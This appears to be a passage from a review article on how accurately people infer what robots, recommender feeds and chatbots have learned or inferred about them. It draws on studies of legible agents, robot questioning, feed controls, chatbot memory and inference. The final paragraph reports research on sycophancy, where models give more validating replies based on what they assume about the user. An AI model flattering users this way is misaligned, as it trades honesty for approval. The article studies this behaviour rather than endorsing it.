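People also found it hard to infer goals from behaviour in a simpler task, in which they had no goals of their own to project. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched recordings of an agent moving around a grid and guessed which of two places it was heading for. They were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The task tested whether people could infer the agent's own goal, not its belief about anyone else's, so it did not measure an estimation gap. But a user who can't tell what a robot is trying to do will struggle to work out what it thinks they want.

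The low score isn't necessarily the participants' fault. An agent on the shortest path may move towards both places for several steps, and even a perfect observer would then have to guess. Ideally, the 59% would be compared with the best possible score on the same recordings.

Yu and colleagues modelled an observer who updates by Bayes' rule after each move:

B(g | moves) ∝ λ(g) · Π π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g).

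B is the observer's belief that the agent is heading for place g, and λ(g) is the probability the observer gave g at the start. The term π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g) is the probability the observer assigns to an agent heading for g making move aᵢ from position sᵢ. The formula multiplies the π terms for all the moves so far.

The observer's conclusion depends on how they assume agents move. The model's predictions matched participants' guesses 50% of the time, no better than chance, when it was built on the assumption that agents always take the shortest path. The match rose to 58% when the model used a pattern of moves learned from people who had played the game. People may therefore expect a machine to move somewhat like a person, though their guesses were so noisy that neither version predicted them well.

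The researchers then used the model to train agents whose movements are easier to read. These agents earned the usual reward for reaching their destination, plus a bonus for moves that would lead the modelled observer to the right answer. In an experiment with 300 people, those who watched agents trained only to reach their destination efficiently, or to move like a person, guessed correctly 55% to 60% of the time. Training for readability raised accuracy significantly, and raised it most when the modelled observer expected human-like movement.

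Readable behaviour also helped people work with an agent. In another experiment, 400 people played a game in which a person and an agent earned points only if they reached the same type of destination, such as a star. They could communicate only by moving. Pairs did best when the agent's training accounted for the inferences its partner would draw. In one layout, that agent first moved up, which signalled that it was going to the star, and 10 of 12 people went to the star too. An agent trained with copies of itself moved down without making its destination clear, and 5 of 13 people matched it.

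### What a robot's questions reveal

Habibian and colleagues applied a similar idea to a robot's belief about a user's preferences, in work first released in 2021 and published in a journal in September 2022. Their dish-stacking robot arm learns by asking users to compare two motions. Robots that learn this way usually choose the question whose answer will teach them most, which can give people a false impression of what the robots have learned.

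Suppose the robot arm knows it should stack the dishes but is unsure how high to carry them. An *informative* question would compare a low motion that ends at the stack with one that stays high and so misses the stack. The answer gives the robot clear evidence about height, but the person may conclude that the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go. A *revealing* question would show two motions that both stack the dishes, one that starts low and rises and one that starts high and descends. The person can see that only the height is in doubt. But because both motions have the same average height, the robot learns nothing from the answer.

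To choose between such questions, the robot needs a model of what people infer from them. Habibian and colleagues assume that people expect a robot's questions to resemble what it has learned. For a question Q and a possible belief z,

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²).

Here, z contains the mean and spread of each feature under that belief, and μ_Q and σ_Q are the mean and spread of the same features across the motions in the question. In this model, a person thinks a robot with belief z is more likely to ask that question when the two sets of numbers are closer, and combines this evidence over the last k questions using Bayes' rule.

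In the dish example, the robot had a mean of 0 and a spread of 0 for distance from the stack, and a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3 for height. Suppose it can ask only the following two questions.

| Question | Motions shown | Distance from stack: mean (spread) | Height: mean (spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | One stacks at height 0.2; one misses by 0.6 at height 0.8 | 0.3 (0.3) | 0.5 (0.3) |
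| Compromise | One stacks at height 0.2; one stacks at height 0.6 | 0 (0) | 0.4 (0.2) |

In the model, a person starts out thinking the robot is equally likely to be sure about stacking, which it is, or unsure, with a mean and spread of 0.3. The person's probability that the robot is sure falls to 37% after three informative questions and rises to 63% after three compromise questions. These shifts come from which motions the robot shows, regardless of the person's answers.

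Habibian and colleagues choose questions by adding the two aims together:

Q* = arg max_Q [ I(θ; q | Q, b_R) + λ · b_H(z*) ].

The first term is how much the robot expects to learn about the person's preferences, θ, from their answer, q, given its current belief, b_R. The second is the probability, b_H, that the modelled person will assign to the robot's actual belief, z*, after seeing the question. The designer sets λ, which determines how much weight the robot gives to being understood. When λ is 0, the robot asks purely informative questions.

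The balance changes during teaching even if λ stays the same. Each answer leaves the robot less to learn, so the first term shrinks and the robot increasingly chooses questions that show the person what it has learned. Habibian and colleagues proved that this happens when the person's preferences are fixed and their answers are consistent with them. Once the robot is certain, it keeps showing what it has learned, so the person has a chance to notice if it is wrong.

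In simulations of a robot arm with 100 artificial users, the average error in users' estimates of the robot's belief after 20 questions was 0.39 with the combined method, compared with 0.73 for informative questions and 0.69 for random ones. The robot also learned as well as it did with informative questions. The artificial users only needed to remember the last three questions. However, they interpreted questions exactly as the robot assumed they would, so experiments with people were needed to test that assumption.

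### Whether people interpret the questions as intended

Habibian and colleagues first tested the model in an online survey of 50 people. They watched a robot arm ask revealing questions about three preferences: its height, its distance from a ball and whether it should finish above a bowl. After each set of three questions, participants rated how well the robot understood each preference. The robot was unsure only about height in half of the sets, and about both height and distance from the ball in the other half.

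| What the robot was unsure about | Rating for height | Rating for ball | Rating for bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 2.71 | 4.67 | 4.15 |
| Height and ball | 2.22 | 2.17 | 3.57 |

On the 5-point scale, the average rating was below the midpoint of 3 for every preference the robot was unsure about and above 3 for every other preference, so people could tell from a few questions which preferences the robot had learned. The survey did not include informative questions, so it can't show that revealing questions are easier to read than informative ones. Participants also watched someone else teach the robot, which may have made them less likely to project their own preferences onto it than people doing the teaching themselves.

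A second survey of 50 people tested whether a robot should reveal its uncertainty about one preference at a time. The robot was again unsure about height and the ball. Participants gave similar ratings whether each question covered all the preferences or only one (P = 0.66). The task involved only three preferences, and Habibian and colleagues expect questions that cover all preferences at once to be harder to follow in more complicated tasks.

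Ten people then taught a real robot arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects. Each person did every task twice, once with informative questions and once with questions chosen by the combined method. On a 7-point scale, they rated how well the questions revealed what the robot had learned, averaging 5.22 with the combined method and 3.12 with informative questions. They also found the combined method's questions easier to answer. At the end, the robot showed them the motion it had learned, and they rated its match to their preferences at 5.92 and 5.47, a difference that was not significant.

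These ratings suggest that the robot could explain itself without learning noticeably less, but they measure only how clear people found the questions. Another study provided a stronger test by comparing people's impressions with what the robot had learned.

### The cup the robot could not learn about

In a further study by Habibian and colleagues, ten new participants taught a robot arm which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on, and whether to place it at the front or the back. The researchers prevented the robot from learning which cup to choose, however participants answered its questions. After 12 questions, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the robot had learned each preference.

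The cup is the most revealing item because someone who assumed that the robot had learned whatever they tried to teach it would be right about the shelf and the position but wrong about the cup. With the combined method, participants recognised that the robot hadn't learned which cup to pick up, and gave it high average ratings for the shelf (6.05) and the position (6.60), which it had learned.

With informative questions, participants gave ratings near the middle of the scale for all three preferences, including 4.50 for the shelf and 4.15 for the position. They did not notice that the robot was failing to learn the cup preference, and they also doubted that it had learned the other two. A teacher with these impressions can't tell where more teaching would help.

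The design resembles a false-belief test, but the robot was uncertain about the cup instead of being confidently wrong. Participants only judged whether it had learned their choice, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed if it had settled on a different cup. The statistical tests also overstate the precision of the results, because they treat 40 ratings from ten people as independent.

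### When people stopped teaching

The same ten people also taught the robot to stack dishes, with a limit of 12 questions. They could stop after any question if they thought the robot was ready to work alone. Habibian and colleagues compared these judgements with the robot's *regret*, which is how much worse its learned behaviour would be than the behaviour the person wanted. They counted the robot as ready once its regret fell below 0.2.

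| | Informative questions | Combined method |
|---|---|---|
| When the robot was typically ready | After 2 to 4 questions | After 2 to 4 questions |
| When participants stopped teaching | Never; they answered all 12 questions | After about 6 questions |

With informative questions, people answered at least eight more than the robot typically needed, and they might have continued longer without the limit. With the combined method, they typically continued for only two to four questions after the robot was ready. One participant changed their preferences several times, so it was unclear when the robot was ready for that person.

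The participants who received informative questions erred in the opposite direction from most speakers and tutors. A likely reason is that the robot kept showing motions that it rated poorly itself. It did this to learn more, but to a person it looked as if it hadn't learned. An ordinary recommender that always offers its best guess would not give this impression, so its users could still err in the usual direction.

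Some people may have continued only to check that the robot behaved consistently. But they could have done the same with the combined method, where they stopped much sooner, so the difference between the two methods is better evidence about their estimates than either stopping point alone.

Some participants said they didn't know which part of a question to focus on. If one motion carries the dishes at the right height but misses the stack, and the other reaches the stack but carries them at the wrong height, it isn't obvious which to choose. Habibian and colleagues had expected people to choose based on the preference that mattered more to them, but now suggest that a robot should vary one preference at a time when asking for information, even if it can vary several when showing what it has learned.

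### Telling people what the robot is unsure about

A robot can also avoid the problem by naming the preference it is unsure about. *Asking Smarter Questions*, published in October 2026, tested this with 12 people who were told to teach a simulated arm to carry a mug of coffee upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person. The robot had already learned from demonstrations that neglected either the laptop or the person. In half the conditions, it named the neglected objective and asked participants to concentrate on it when comparing motions.

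After ten questions, the robot learned the task significantly better when it named the objective. Participants also found its questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand. They did not feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they did not clearly prefer the version that named the objective. One participant said that teaching the robot was easier when they knew what it was unclear about.

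Other participants found the advice restrictive. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named objective over the others, and another preferred to balance the objectives themselves. When people consider only distance from the laptop, their answers can't teach the robot how to weigh that distance against keeping the mug upright. In simulations with one neglected objective, the robot's performance rose over the first few questions and then fell. The researchers suggest widening the request as the robot learns, but they haven't tested when to do so.

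In the experiment with people, the robot always named the right objective because the researchers had supplied it. A robot that has to identify its own uncertainty could name the wrong objective, and its teachers would then concentrate on teaching something it had already learned. The experiment also gave people the robot's uncertainty directly, so it didn't test how well they could infer it.

Habibian and colleagues recommend studying augmented reality and touch, alongside the robot's movements, as ways of informing users. They cite headset studies from 2018 and 2019 about showing people how a robot intends to move. A headset that drew the arm's intended path would show the height the robot had chosen, but not whether it was sure that the user wanted that height. The headset could show this uncertainty by drawing the best path for each of several sets of preferences the robot still considered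 possible. A device that vibrated when the robot was unsure would also need to indicate which preference it was unsure about.

### When someone else has taught the robot

A user's estimate of what a robot knows can become wrong if the robot learns something while the user is away. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, give the example of a family teaching a robot to set the table. One person teaches it where the cutlery goes on Monday, and another corrects the position of the mug on Thursday. When the first person returns, they may waste time teaching it about the mug.

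Mirenzi and Admoni measure how far such a teacher has fallen behind in bits:

D = log₂(V_T / V_R).

V_R is the share of all possible preferences that the robot still considers, and V_T is the share that the teacher thinks it still considers. If the robot has narrowed the possibilities to one-eighth but the teacher thinks half remain, then D = log₂(0.5 / 0.125) = 2 bits. D rises by one bit if the robot learns something that halves its remaining possibilities and the teacher doesn't notice. It falls by one bit if a true statement from the robot halves the possibilities that the teacher thinks remain.

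This expresses an estimation gap as lost teaching. If D is 2 bits, a lesson that the teacher expects to convey 2 bits could teach the robot nothing, because the robot may already have ruled out everything the lesson excludes. The calculation is exact only if each lesson rules out possibilities completely and the teacher's only error is having missed some lessons. It doesn't apply to teachers who overestimate what the robot has learned.

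The robot updates teachers by showing them two table settings and marking the one it now believes is better. One method chooses a pair that summarises the robot's average belief. The other considers the pairs consistent with that belief and chooses the one that should most correct the teacher's estimate of the robot's belief. The robot can't see this estimate, so it calculates one by assuming that the teacher learns from each lesson and statement the same way it does.

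In simulations, four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons. In a task with 20 features, they needed about 16 rounds to reach the same standard if they always knew the robot's belief and 22 if they received no information about it. The corrective statements reduced the number of rounds to about 19, while the summaries gave no benefit in tasks of that size. The corrective statements also did the most to narrow the gap between the robot's belief and the teachers' estimates of it.

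The benefit was smaller with people. Mirenzi and Admoni analysed 101 participants who taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. The participants alternated with an artificial teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. In the two conditions with statements, they had to describe in their own words what the robot believed before each of their own lessons, or write that they weren't sure.

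The robot ended with a more accurate belief after corrective statements than after no statements, by 0.30 standard deviations of the differences between each person's results, and than after summaries, by 0.24. When the researchers counted only the improvement during the participants' own lessons, corrective statements still beat no statements but no longer clearly beat summaries (P = 0.476). People may therefore benefit from hearing what a robot has learned, but not much more when the statement is chosen to correct their particular misunderstanding.

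Mirenzi and Admoni measured the estimation gap only in the simulations. Their human participants rated how much the robot had learned about each object after each turn, but the published results cover the robot's learning, not the accuracy of those ratings. Comparing the ratings with the robot's recorded belief would show whether the statements worked by correcting people's estimates or in some other way, such as by giving them ideas for what to teach next.

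## How well people read recommender systems

Researchers can read a robot's beliefs from its software, but outsiders can't do this with a commercial feed. Most studies of recommenders therefore record people's theories of how a feed works, without checking what the feed has inferred about them. These studies show what users expect a click or a dislike to do, but not how accurately they guess what the feed has inferred.

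Two other kinds of evidence come closer to measuring how accurately people read these systems. Some platforms show users a list of the interests inferred about them, and researchers have asked people how they react to it. Auditors have also used automated accounts to test how feeds respond to feedback, which helps show whether users are right about what the controls do. In both cases, platforms mostly infer interests, which may differ from goals, as when someone who watches betting videos every night wants to stop.

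### Seeing the inferred profile

In 2018, Facebook users could open a page called "Your ad preferences", which listed interests and traits that Facebook had inferred for advertisers. The list drew on what people posted, liked and shared, and sometimes on their visits to other websites. *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin and Rainie, 2019) reports a Pew Research Center survey that directed a representative sample of 963 US adult users to this page. In the sample, 88% found that Facebook had put them in at least one category. Before the survey, 74% had not known that the list existed, and 12% had.

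Most people thought the list was roughly right. Of the sample, 13% said it reflected their interests very accurately and 46% somewhat accurately, while 27% said it was not very or not at all accurate. About half of the sample also had a political label, and 73% of those people considered it accurate. Self-described moderates were more likely to reject their label (36%) than liberals (20%) or conservatives (25%).

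Büchi, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2021), in *Making sense of algorithmic profiling*, surveyed 292 US Facebook users in late 2019. Only 21% had ever visited the page showing their inferred interests, and 13% had visited the page showing their categories. Both pages were at least seven steps from the home screen. About 48% thought the categories described them accurately, and 28% thought they did not.

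These ratings measure system error as users see it, not the estimation gap, because participants didn't have to guess what was on the list before opening it. The ratings may also overstate Facebook's accuracy, since an entry such as "travel" fits most people and neither study had participants rate a stranger's list for comparison.

Surprise is closer to the estimation gap, because it suggests that a profile, accurate or not, differs from what the user expected. Some of Büchi and colleagues' participants were shocked by how much Facebook had inferred, which means they had underestimated what it knew. Others laughed at its mistakes, including a white woman whom Facebook had taken for a black man and a dog lover whose listed interests included cats. Many had expected something more sophisticated, so they had overestimated what Facebook knew. Büchi and colleagues describe disappointment as the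 more prominent reaction, but they don't report what share of participants had each reaction.

Surprise is an imprecise measure, however. Some participants were surprised that Facebook used details such as their education for advertising, but that is surprise at how Facebook uses its beliefs, not at the beliefs themselves. The researchers also asked people to write down what surprised them, which probably made surprise more common in the answers. According to Büchi and colleagues, an earlier study by Hautea and colleagues traced people's surprise at their Facebook and Google profiles to four kinds of wrong inference: those that were irrelevant, those that were outdated, those unconnected to anything the person had done online, and those that were really about friends or family.

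In a separate Pew survey, 28% of social media users thought platforms would find it hard to work out their politics. Hitlin and Rainie note that this nearly matches the 27% of labelled Facebook users who rejected their political label. But the two figures come from different people answering different questions, so the match doesn't show that individuals know when Facebook is wrong about them.

### Users' theories of the recommender

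Another Pew survey, which Meyer (2018) reports in *As Facebook Explains Itself to Congress*, found that most US adults who use Facebook don't properly understand why they see particular posts. For *Exploring Mental Models for Transparent and Controllable Recommender Systems*, Ngo, Kunkel and Ziegler (2020) interviewed ten regular Netflix users. They were uncertain and confused about its recommendations, but their accounts shared four steps: Netflix collects data, infers a profile of the user, compares users or items, and generates recommendations. *Does the User Have A Theory of the Recommender?* (2022), also based on interviews, concluded that users have a sophisticated understanding of how recommenders behave. These findings are compatible, because a person can know that Netflix has a profile of them without knowing what is in it.

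Participants in Büchi and colleagues' study usually attributed their profiles to one visible cause, such as what they had clicked or bought. Only ten mentioned algorithms, and nobody mentioned Instagram or WhatsApp, which Facebook also owns. A few suspected that Facebook listened to their conversations. Theories like these limit what users can guess. Someone who thinks Facebook uses only what they post will overlook anything it has inferred from their visits to other sites.

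In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), Li, Kuo and colleagues asked 34 people, mostly aged 18 to 25, how they influenced their feeds. Most used Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, or Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app for sharing posts and videos.

| Action | People who reported it | What they wanted it to convey |
|---|---|---|
| Marking a post "Not interested" | 21 | Show me less of this |
| Ignoring a post or swiping past it | 20 | The same, but more mildly |
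| Starting a new search | 19 | I have a new interest, or my feed is too repetitive |
| Clicking on a post | 14 | Show me more of this |
| Leaving the app for a while | 12 | These recommendations no longer suit me |
| Lingering on a post | 4 | Show me more of this |

All but the first of these actions look like ordinary use. Li and colleagues call them *intentional implicit feedback* when people perform them to change the feed. A recommender that receives only the click can't easily distinguish curiosity about the post from an attempt to change the feed.

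Participants chose their signals based on quite specific theories of how the platforms worked. One thought the platform reduced an unwanted topic slightly, waited to see if she noticed, and then reduced it further, so she believed she had to keep objecting. Another avoided "Not interested" because she thought that if many people used it, a post might not reach those who needed it. A fan of the anime series *Haikyuu!!* moved on to a different series and searched for it, but still got *Haikyuu!!* posts and concluded that the platform hadn't registered the change. That may be right, or the platform may have recorded the new interest and kept the old one. Li and colleagues couldn't check because they had no access to the platforms' user profiles.

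### Steering a feed

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people's theories about an algorithm change what they do. They analysed data from 657 people who used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. A third group received no such information. The songs were random throughout, so only the participants' ideas about the algorithm differed.

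People told that likes and dislikes mattered used them on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for people told that listening time mattered. The listening-time group also gave about three fewer likes and dislikes than the group given no information, although their instructions hadn't mentioned these buttons. This suggests that people already believed likes matter and partly gave up that belief when they were told something different.

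Incentives also changed how participants behaved. Half expected personalised recommendations at the end, while the rest thought the study was about the general population's taste. Those expecting recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs and skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds.

In answer to a follow-up question, about 47% of participants described steering their feeds in everyday life. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times, and the results varied widely (standard deviation of 19 percentage points), so this figure is rough. One participant had liked a Blink-182 song they hated to hear more punk. Another sometimes withheld a like from a song they enjoyed to avoid a feed full of similar artists.

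Cen and colleagues contrast such people with a *naive* user, who simply responds to each item in the way that is most enjoyable at the time. A *strategic* user chooses a way of responding, π, to maximise

E[ Σ U(Z_t, B_t) ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

Z_t is the item recommended at step t, B_t is the user's response, U is how much the user gets out of it, and T is the number of steps the user plans for. Later recommendations depend on earlier responses through the algorithm as the user imagines it. The user's choice depends on this theory of the algorithm, which may be wrong, whereas the person's choice in the cooperative games described earlier depended on the robot's true belief.

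Suppose a cat video is worth 3 to a user who expects ten more recommendations. They think watching it would turn all ten into cat videos worth 1 each, while skipping it would bring a varied feed worth 2 each. By that reasoning, watching gives 3 + 10 × 1 = 13 and skipping gives 10 × 2 = 20, so they skip it. If watching would actually have changed only one recommendation, it would have given 3 + 1 + 9 × 2 = 22. In that case, their mistake made them miss a video they would have enjoyed and gave the recommender misleading evidence that they dislike cats.

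Because the songs were random, the experiment couldn't show whether steering works or whether people's theories about real feeds are accurate.

### Whether the controls work

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) tested YouTube's controls with 139 automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as antitheism (active criticism of religion) or right-wing politics. This raised the topic's share of the homepage to between 20% and 37%, depending on the topic. Most of the accounts then tried 40 times to remove the topic, each repeating a single method.

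Mozilla's *Does this button work?* describes an experiment with 22,722 volunteers. According to Liu and colleagues, Mozilla gave the volunteers a browser extension with a "Stop Recommending" button and randomly assigned which of YouTube's own controls the button pressed in the background. Mozilla then measured how many recommendations similar to the rejected videos each control prevented.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed US adults who used YouTube. Each control's ratings below come from 48 to 122 people who had used it against unwanted recommendations.

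| Control | Average cut in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | People who knew of it | Rated effectiveness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 88% | 11% | 56% | 3.42 |
| Delete from watch history | 77% | 29% | 51% | 3.76 |
| Don't recommend channel | 49% | 43% | 35% | 4.10 |
| Dislike | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones | 12% | 94% | 2.52 |

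Liu and colleagues point out that users rated "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested", contrary to the audit. But users' ratings put five of the six pairs of controls in the same order as Mozilla's results (τ = 0.67), and only three in the same order as the audit (τ = 0). Four controls are too few to settle the matter, but users may have been right about their own experience. The audit's automated accounts persistently rejected a topic and watched nothing while doing so, unlike most people. Mozilla's figures are probably the better guide for someone who presses a button once or twice and carries on watching.

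"Don't recommend channel" also has a visible effect that matches its name. In the audit, after accounts rejected channels, those channels made up at most 2% of their homepage recommendations, although other channels on the same topic still made up 16% to 24%. Users can easily check that a channel is gone, but with "Not interested" it is unclear what should disappear.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that TikTok's controls had a clear effect. The researchers set up automated accounts that watched videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then replayed each account's viewing record from new accounts to create copies with the same history. This let them compare different kinds of feedback. In a first test with cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for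 those that marked it "Not interested". In 15 further runs across the three topics, "Not interested" reduced the topic significantly more than skipping in 10, and the other five showed no significant difference.

Some accounts then started watching the topic again. In 11 of 15 runs, accounts that had skipped the topic received significantly more of it than copies that kept skipping it. The same happened in 5 of 15 runs for accounts that had used "Not interested". Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, though a feed that follows people's interests should respond when they return to a topic. The result shows that "Not interested" isn't permanent, so users who think it is will overestimate its effect on what TikTok believes about them.

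All these percentages may soon be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only for a short time.

### How a control that seems to do nothing misleads users

Someone who marks cooking videos "Not interested" but keeps seeing them may well conclude that the recommender still believes they like cooking. But the recommender may have updated that belief and still show the videos, either because they are popular or because the button doesn't affect that part of the service.

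In Liu and colleagues' audit, among accounts that used "Not interested" on antitheist videos, the topic fell from 42% to 2% of homepage recommendations. In the list beside a video, its share did not change significantly (40% to 48%). The researchers always opened an antitheist video to collect that list, so that video probably led YouTube to recommend similar ones. Someone who chose mainly from this list would think YouTube still considered them keen on antitheism, while someone who used the same account's homepage would conclude the opposite.

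Suppose a user is 80% sure that pressing the button has changed the recommender's belief. They expect a 10% chance of seeing cooking on the next page if the belief has changed and an 80% chance if it hasn't. When cooking appears, the two possibilities have weights of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 under Bayes' rule, so the user's confidence that the belief has changed falls to 0.08 / 0.24 = 33%. After a second such page, it falls to 6%. But if the button never affects those pages, cooking was equally likely whether or not the belief had changed, and the user should have stayed at 80%. The user updated correctly, but a wrong theory of the button left them 94% sure, without evidence, that the belief hadn't changed.

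A control that does nothing can also seem to work. One participant in Li and colleagues' study watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, and his feed filled with AI content. He stopped using the app for a while and saw less of it when he returned. The break may have helped, but the topic might have faded anyway. Kaplan and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by giving feedback from one copy of an account and not from another, but an ordinary user has nothing to compare their feed with.

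Mozilla found that users often worked out YouTube's controls by trial and error, and some concluded that nothing worked. One volunteer removed from their watch history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough, and was still getting similar medical stories three months later. Another participant in Li and colleagues' study used "Not interested" less often because it removed only closely related posts. If users give up on a control that works slowly or only in some places, they leave the recommender's mistakes uncorrected.

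### Profiles that users can edit

In December 2025, Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm" for US users of Reels, its short-video feed. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) explains that the feature shows users an AI-generated summary of the topics Instagram thinks they care about and lets them type in topics they want to see more or less of. Instagram extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June, and it is now available worldwide in English. Unlike Facebook's old advertising page, the feature is meant to show what influences the recommendations themselves.

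Two features could help users interpret the list. Posts recommended because of a listed interest carry a label such as "From Running", so a user can tell which entry to change. Social Media Today reports that users can also tap an interest to see examples of the videos it covers, which is useful because Instagram may apply a label like "street style" to different videos than the user would.

The list may not include everything Instagram believes about a user, since Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* describes several models working together, with signals that change often. Social Media Today suggests the feature may give people only the illusion of influence. Instagram's announcement includes no figures on how much an edit changes a feed, and independent researchers do not appear to have tested it. They could adapt Kaplan and colleagues' method by copying an account, removing one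 topic from one copy and comparing the next few hundred recommendations for each.

The feature also allows a more direct test of the estimation gap. Before opening the page, people could write down ten topics they expect to find there and, separately, ten they want to see. Suppose Instagram's list includes six of the topics a user expected and five of the ones they wanted. Simply listing what they wanted would have scored five, so the user did only slightly better than projection. People whose interests had recently changed, like the former *Haikyuu!!* fan, would be especially useful participants, because what they want is more likely to differ from what Instagram has inferred.

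## How well people read chatbots and AI assistants

Unlike video feeds, chatbots reply in ordinary language, but users still have to guess what a chatbot has kept from earlier sessions, what it has inferred about them, and how it interprets their current request. Suppose a traveller once asked an assistant for the cheapest flight to a wedding and now asks for "a good flight to Lisbon". The assistant may have kept the earlier request, and it may have inferred that the traveller is short of money, though they never said so. It also has to decide whether "good" means cheap or fast.

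Users can be right about how an AI system interprets their present request, what it remembers about them, or what it infers about them, and still be wrong about the others. Only the interpretation of the request is always a belief about the user's goals. What the system remembers or infers is often a stored fact or personal attribute, which can influence that belief without being part of it.

### What the chatbot has kept

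For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China about how they thought chatbots remember things, focusing on ChatGPT's memory feature. Participants described memory in four ways.

| What they thought memory was | How it affected them |
|---|---|
| A buffer that lasts for one conversation | Opened a new chat when the chatbot was stuck on a flawed instruction |
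| Part of the model's training data | Worried that private information would become permanent or reach other people |
| Active processing, in which the chatbot summarises or selects what to keep | One thought that users could direct it by telling it to "remember something" |
| They didn't know | No consistent effect; one was unsure whether chatbots had a memory at all |

Opening a new chat removes a misunderstanding that exists only in the old conversation. But if the travel assistant has saved the note "prefers cheap flights", it will carry over. A user with the buffer theory will think the assistant is starting afresh, and may see its next cheap suggestion as a new mistake rather than the old one repeated. A user who thinks their chats become training data may see little point in deleting the note.

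The active-processing theory is the closest to how ChatGPT's saved memories work, and people with technical experience often held it. They still can't use it to work out what the chatbot has saved. Dash and colleagues found that most of the saved information was never something users asked it to keep. An AI researcher was among the people who couldn't describe the memory feature from experience.

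The interviews covered stored facts, not goals, and no one checked what participants said against their saved entries. Participants were young, and some still used GPT-3.5. People who have since seen ChatGPT's summary of the information it has about them may think differently.

### What the chatbot can infer

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested whether people can predict what a language model can infer from a text. They showed 240 US adults four short comments each, from a set of 32 that a model had written. Participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight attributes, including age, location, education and occupation. The answer key listed one inferable attribute per comment, but participants didn't know this.

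On average, participants rated the listed attribute "likely" or "very likely" 48% of the time, compared with 40% expected from random choices on the five-point scale. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Only 8% identified all four attributes, and 14% identified none. Frequent users of language models did no better than others.

This score doesn't penalise false alarms, so answering "likely" to everything would earn full marks. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated a second score, with half the marks for the listed attribute and half for ruling out the other seven. Participants averaged 0.58, well above the 0.40 expected from random answers. But answering "unlikely" to everything would score 0.50, so the average participant scored only slightly higher than someone could without reading the comments.

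The answer key is also open to question. In one comment, the writer says turning 30 was fine and that people respected them for "driving them around". The key lists occupation as the attribute, because the writer is a taxi driver. A participant who thought a model could infer the writer's age would lose marks, even though the comment practically states it. Participants often chose age for comments about occupation, and this example suggests that some had good reason to.

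Participants then learned which attribute a model could infer and tried to rewrite the comment to hide it. This tested whether they knew which words revealed it. They succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT. One comment revealed its writer's education by mentioning an MBA. A participant who changed "MBA" to "my degree" hid the education level, while another removed "career-wise" and left "MBA" in place. Replacing a detail with something more general usually worked better than paraphrasing, which often kept the clue.

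*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) used people's own conversations, whereas the work above concerns personal attributes in comments by invented people. Its tool extracts facts from a person's ChatGPT history and draws conclusions that go beyond them. For example, it might infer that someone who asks for help with a sick-leave email feels under pressure at work. The conclusions fall into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, habits, relationships and goals.

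Eighteen regular ChatGPT users explored the conclusions about themselves for about 15 minutes. They then rated two from each category, one they had picked and one the tool had flagged as especially sensitive. One person had only one conclusion about relationships, so there were 215 ratings in total.

Participants considered 77% of the conclusions accurate, and their average comfort with them was 4.0 out of 5. Even so, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Among the conclusions that participants found intrusive, average comfort was 3.17 for those that did not surprise them and 1.74 for those that did.

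Fifteen participants wondered how the system could have known something. One didn't dispute the conclusion that she might be socially isolated, but it startled her, and she had apparently underestimated how much her messages revealed. Other people were surprised by mistakes. The tool had treated details from a job advertisement that one participant pasted into a chat as facts about that participant, and it had inferred a habit from another's single request.

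Participants wanted to correct wrong conclusions and to restrict who could use the accurate ones. They were fairly comfortable with the AI company using these conclusions to improve conversations (3.75 out of 5), but less comfortable with advertisers using them (2.58) or outside tools acting on them (2.34). Some also objected to accurate conclusions that seemed irrelevant. One participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about family.

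As with Facebook's list of interests, surprise is only a rough sign of an estimation gap, because participants didn't predict the conclusions beforehand and hindsight may have dulled their surprise. The researchers' tool drew the conclusions, so they show what a model could infer from the chats, and ChatGPT may not have inferred the same things. The results above combine all six categories, so they don't show whether conclusions about goals surprised participants more than the other conclusions did.

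### What the chatbot thinks a request is for

Someone who asks a chatbot "did I do something wrong?" may want reassurance or an honest opinion. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) had models score nine assumptions about a user from 0 to 1, including how much the user was seeking validation. They then trained probes to predict these scores from the models' activations. For most of the probes, shifting a model's activations along the probe's direction changed how validating its replies were, so these probes measured something at least related to what drove the replies.

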